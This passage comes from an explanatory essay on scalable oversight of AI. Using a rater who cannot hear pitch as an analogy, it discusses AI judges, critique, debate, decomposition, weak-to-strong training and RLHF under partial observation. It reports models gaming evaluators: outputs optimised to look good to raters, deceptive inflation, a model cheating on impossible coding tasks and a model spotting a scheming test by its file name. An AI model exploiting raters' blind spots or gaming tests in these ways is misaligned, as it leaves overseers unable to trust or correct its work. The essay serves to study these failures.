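The second comparison slightly favours the judge. The researchers compared its scores with the average of all the experts who rated a clip, but compared each expert's scores with the average of the other experts. With five raters per clip, correcting for this would raise the expert's figure to about 0.27. By the same arithmetic, a judge that matched the experts' shared opinion perfectly would reach roughly 0.7, well above both the expert's figure and the judge's.

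Qwen3-Omni's 0.30 also seems to come mostly from judging the match to the prompt rather than quality. When the researchers predicted the model's quality scores from the experts' ratings of both, the match to the prompt got a weight of 0.37 and quality only 0.07. The experts' two ratings correlate at 0.74, so a judge can score well on quality by attending to the match to the prompt.

The results depend heavily on the set-up. Music Flamingo's correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 depending on how the instruction was worded. On the SongEval songs, the judges' correlations were much higher, at 0.27 to 0.67, and Qwen2.5-Omni went from the weakest of the five to the best of the four smaller ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't test closed commercial models, which may behave differently. They also didn't test tuning by itself, which a developer could do by shifting the pitch of the voice in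 a song by 50 cents and checking whether the judge's score falls.

Using several AI judges may not help much if they share the same habits. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested language models on whether a summary was supported by the article it summarised. Two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agree 73% of the time. Yet a dedicated model trained on such ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, against at most 0.50 for the language models. Gehrmann takes the 89% as a sign that the two models rely on similar features. A developer who counted them as two independent votes would make the same mistake as one who trusted the seven listeners who followed loudness.

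### Critique

AI can also help the rater instead of replacing her. In a method called critique, a second model looks for faults in the first model's work, and the rater decides whether they are real.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI models in every role. A proposer solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The researchers used a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

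The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit over a single critique.

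In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge repeated the critic's claims as if they were testimony. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, and nobody knows whether this pattern holds for work that software can't verify.

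If it does hold, a missing percept is a serious obstacle to critique. If the critique is that the voice goes flat at 1 minute 12 seconds, an untrained listener can replay the bar, compare it with a corrected version and perhaps hear the difference. The woman with amusia has to take the claim on trust, however many times she replays the bar. She can check it with a pitch display, but only if she trusts the display more than the critic.

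*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this kind of checking mathematically. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a critic wrongly says that a voice is in tune, and each check made with a display passes this claim 10% of the time. Three independent checks would all pass it one time in a thousand. But if someone with amusia checks by ear and every voice sounds in tune to her, she will pass the claim however many times she checks.

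### Debate

In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend when the opponent can point out its weaknesses.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

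Those percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The debate shifted people away from wrong answers, but in a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% that guessing would give.

Pooling people's judgments by weighted voting gave a better result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carries over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but the figures they give, a rise from 50.6% to 58.4% with a p-value of 1.0, provide no evidence for this.

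AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be chance (p = 0.068). When similar judges deliberated as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong one. Something similar could happen if the three listeners who hear the tuning discussed each pair with the seven who don't. Recording everyone's vote before any discussion would be safer.

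Another approach is to have the two models work through their disagreement together. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judge but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse for stronger ones. The stronger judges could probably learn more from hearing the models argue against each other.

A debate about tuning helps a judge with amusia if one side can point to something she can check, such as a frequency on the display. If the two sides agree that the voice is 50 cents flat but disagree about whether this spoils the song, neither can show her anything that would settle it. She can still compare their arguments, but she may just choose the better speaker.

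These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported in October that no leading AI developer was documented using such oversight protocols in production.

### Breaking the judgment into parts

Decomposition replaces a hard question with easier ones. A developer could isolate the voice and ask whether each note is in tune, instead of asking about the whole performance. This should help untrained listeners, since the drums and guitars no longer cover the voice. It wouldn't help someone with severe amusia judging by ear, because judging a single note requires the same ability as judging the whole performance.

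*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises two problems with checking AI-written safety research by decomposing the task into smaller questions. Some of those questions still call for difficult judgments, such as how relevant an experiment is. And even when the answers are right, combining them can be hard because their errors may be related.

Singing illustrates the second problem. Suppose a singer makes each of 20 rising intervals in a song 5 cents too small, an error that hardly anyone would notice. A rater who checks the intervals one by one approves them all. But the errors all go the same way, so she finishes 100 cents flat, one piano key below where she should be. If their directions had been random, she would typically have finished about 22 cents off (5 × √20). Checking more intervals wouldn't reveal the drift, so someone has to compare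 the pitch at the end of the song with the pitch at the beginning.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a model is safe. Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they could all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A different hope is that a capable model can learn the right thing from flawed supervision. The model may already represent what the supervisor is trying to convey, in which case the labels would only need to identify it.

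Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by training a strong model on labels from a much weaker one. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the same fraction as in the sandwiching example, with the weak model in place of the unaided group and the strong model trained on correct labels in place of the experts. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, recovered roughly half the gap on standard language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also reinforced its own confident answers. But on the task closest to rating songs, predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the strong model typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

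A music model trained on many recordings has probably learned what in-tune singing sounds like, so its supervisors may not need to hear tuning well. The result depends on what they do when they can't hear it. Suppose 40% of the votes come from people who hear the tuning and choose the better-tuned song 80% of the time, and that tuning and production are unrelated across the dataset. The table shows how many votes a model would predict correctly by following one simple rule.

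| What the other 60% of votes follow | Rule: choose the better-tuned song | Rule: choose the fuller production |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they guess) | 62% | 50% |
| Production | 62% | 80% |

If the raters who can't hear tuning guess, tuning is the only pattern in the ratings for the model to learn, and it can end up detecting tuning more reliably than the average rater. But if those raters judge by production instead, the model does better by copying them, and a more capable model will copy them more accurately.

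Another version of the idea is to train a model on cases that people can judge and rely on it to do well on harder ones. For example, a developer could collect votes on 100-cent errors and hope that the model also learns to avoid 50-cent errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer can't confirm that this worked without some way to evaluate the harder cases. For tuning, listeners who have passed a 50-cent test can do that evaluation.

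### When raters observe only part of the outcome

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what they are rating. In their theory, the evaluator observes o but the full outcome is s. She has a belief about how likely each outcome is, given what she observes, and she rates by the value she expects:

rating(o) = sum over all outcomes of P(s given o) × value(s)

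With enough votes, the reward model learns these ratings, and the generator then maximises them instead of the true values.

Suppose the woman with amusia is rating songs for her sister's wedding, and the guests value good tuning at 3 points and full production at 1. She can hear only the production. She assumes, from what people have told her about recordings, that 80% of fully produced songs and 60% of thin ones are in tune. She rates a fully produced song 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 and a thin one 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If her assumptions are correct, these ratings are accurate on average.

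Training can then make her assumptions false. If the generator learns to make full songs but only 20% of them are in tune, their true average is 1.6, but she still rates them 3.4. Thin songs that are always in tune would be worth 3.

Lang and colleagues proved that if training finds a system that is best by the ratings but not by the true values, that system must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal one. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the system's work by more. In overjustification, the system gives up something valuable to stop evaluators underestimating its work.

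A pitch display would reduce the first fault for tuning but could encourage the second. Raters who rely on the display will favour voices that stay exactly on the grid lines. The generator could satisfy them by removing slides and vibrato that listeners enjoy.

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs doesn't always solve the problem. Even if the developer knows that she assumes 80% and 60%, her votes reveal only the difference between her two ratings, which is

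value of production + 0.2 × value of tuning = 1.6

Values of 1 for production and 3 for tuning fit this equation, as do 1.6 and 0, or 0 and 8. More votes of the same kind can't show which values are right, but votes on pairs whose tuning she can read from a display could.

Evaluators with perfect hearing can also observe too little. If they decide before the end of a clip, as most of CMI-Pref's annotators did, their votes will do little to train a generator to get the rest of the clip right.

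### Optimisation and the errors that reviewers miss

The previous examples involve a single hidden quality. Bowkis and colleagues make a broader argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Suppose a system's work contains 100 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. After each review, training removes the faults they caught.

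| | Obvious faults left | Subtle faults left | Share the next review will catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one review | 10 | 90 | 18% |
| After two reviews | 1 | 81 | 11% |

The first review finds 100 faults, the second 18 and the third 9. The work has improved, but 73 faults remain after the third review, and nearly all are subtle. A reviewer who judges quality by the falling number of faults found will be far too confident.

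Training can also add faults. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about this problem, describes feedback as selecting for outputs that look good to the rater but are bad. Training makes the kinds of misleading output she misses more common and the kinds she catches rarer, so misleading outputs become harder to catch over time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones for other reasons too. An AI may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, a research agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could work out from the name that it is being tested for scheming. The agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and agents built from the same model may all make the same mistake.

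This is mainly an argument, not an experimental result. The paper cites cases of current models misbehaving, such as Claude Opus 4.7 attempting to cheat in 45% of trials on impossible coding tasks. But people found those errors, and the paper describes many such errors as relatively easy to catch. They don't show how many others went unnoticed.

### Where the parallel fails

The main difference between songs and superhuman research is that some people can judge songs well. A test lasting a few minutes can identify people who hear the fault in song A, but there may be nobody who can judge research beyond human ability. Sandwiching can show that a method works where experts can check it. Using the method beyond that point means trusting that it will still work.

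Even for present-day research, expert judgments are much less settled than judgments of pitch. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to evaluate AI-written research proposals. When comparing two proposals for the same question, the researchers initially agreed with each other only 53% of the time. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 68% among the judgments they felt strongly confident about.

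The reasons for disagreement resemble those among song raters. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is closer to a difference in taste. In another 23% they had different expectations about facts that nobody had established, such as how well a technique would generalise. This last reason has no real equivalent among song raters, because anyone can measure whether the voice is flat.

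AI judges can't yet substitute for expert raters. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference, and estimate that experts would be right on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

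A planted error is the nearest research equivalent of a voice shifted by 50 cents. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would measure what reviewers can detect, but only for the kinds of error the first team thinks of.

In some ways, research is easier to oversee than music. A person who can't follow a mathematical proof can have software check every step, and a non-specialist can learn the background to an argument, while lessons may do nothing for amusia. But a proof checker, like a pitch display, can only check correctness, so someone still has to decide whether the theorem matters. AI research may also become harder to judge with each new model, whereas the woman with amusia will probably miss the same pitch errors in ten years' time.

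Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. If a developer releases song A, some listeners will complain that the singer is flat, and the developer can fix the next version. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in safety research on very capable AI may not be correctable in this way, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.
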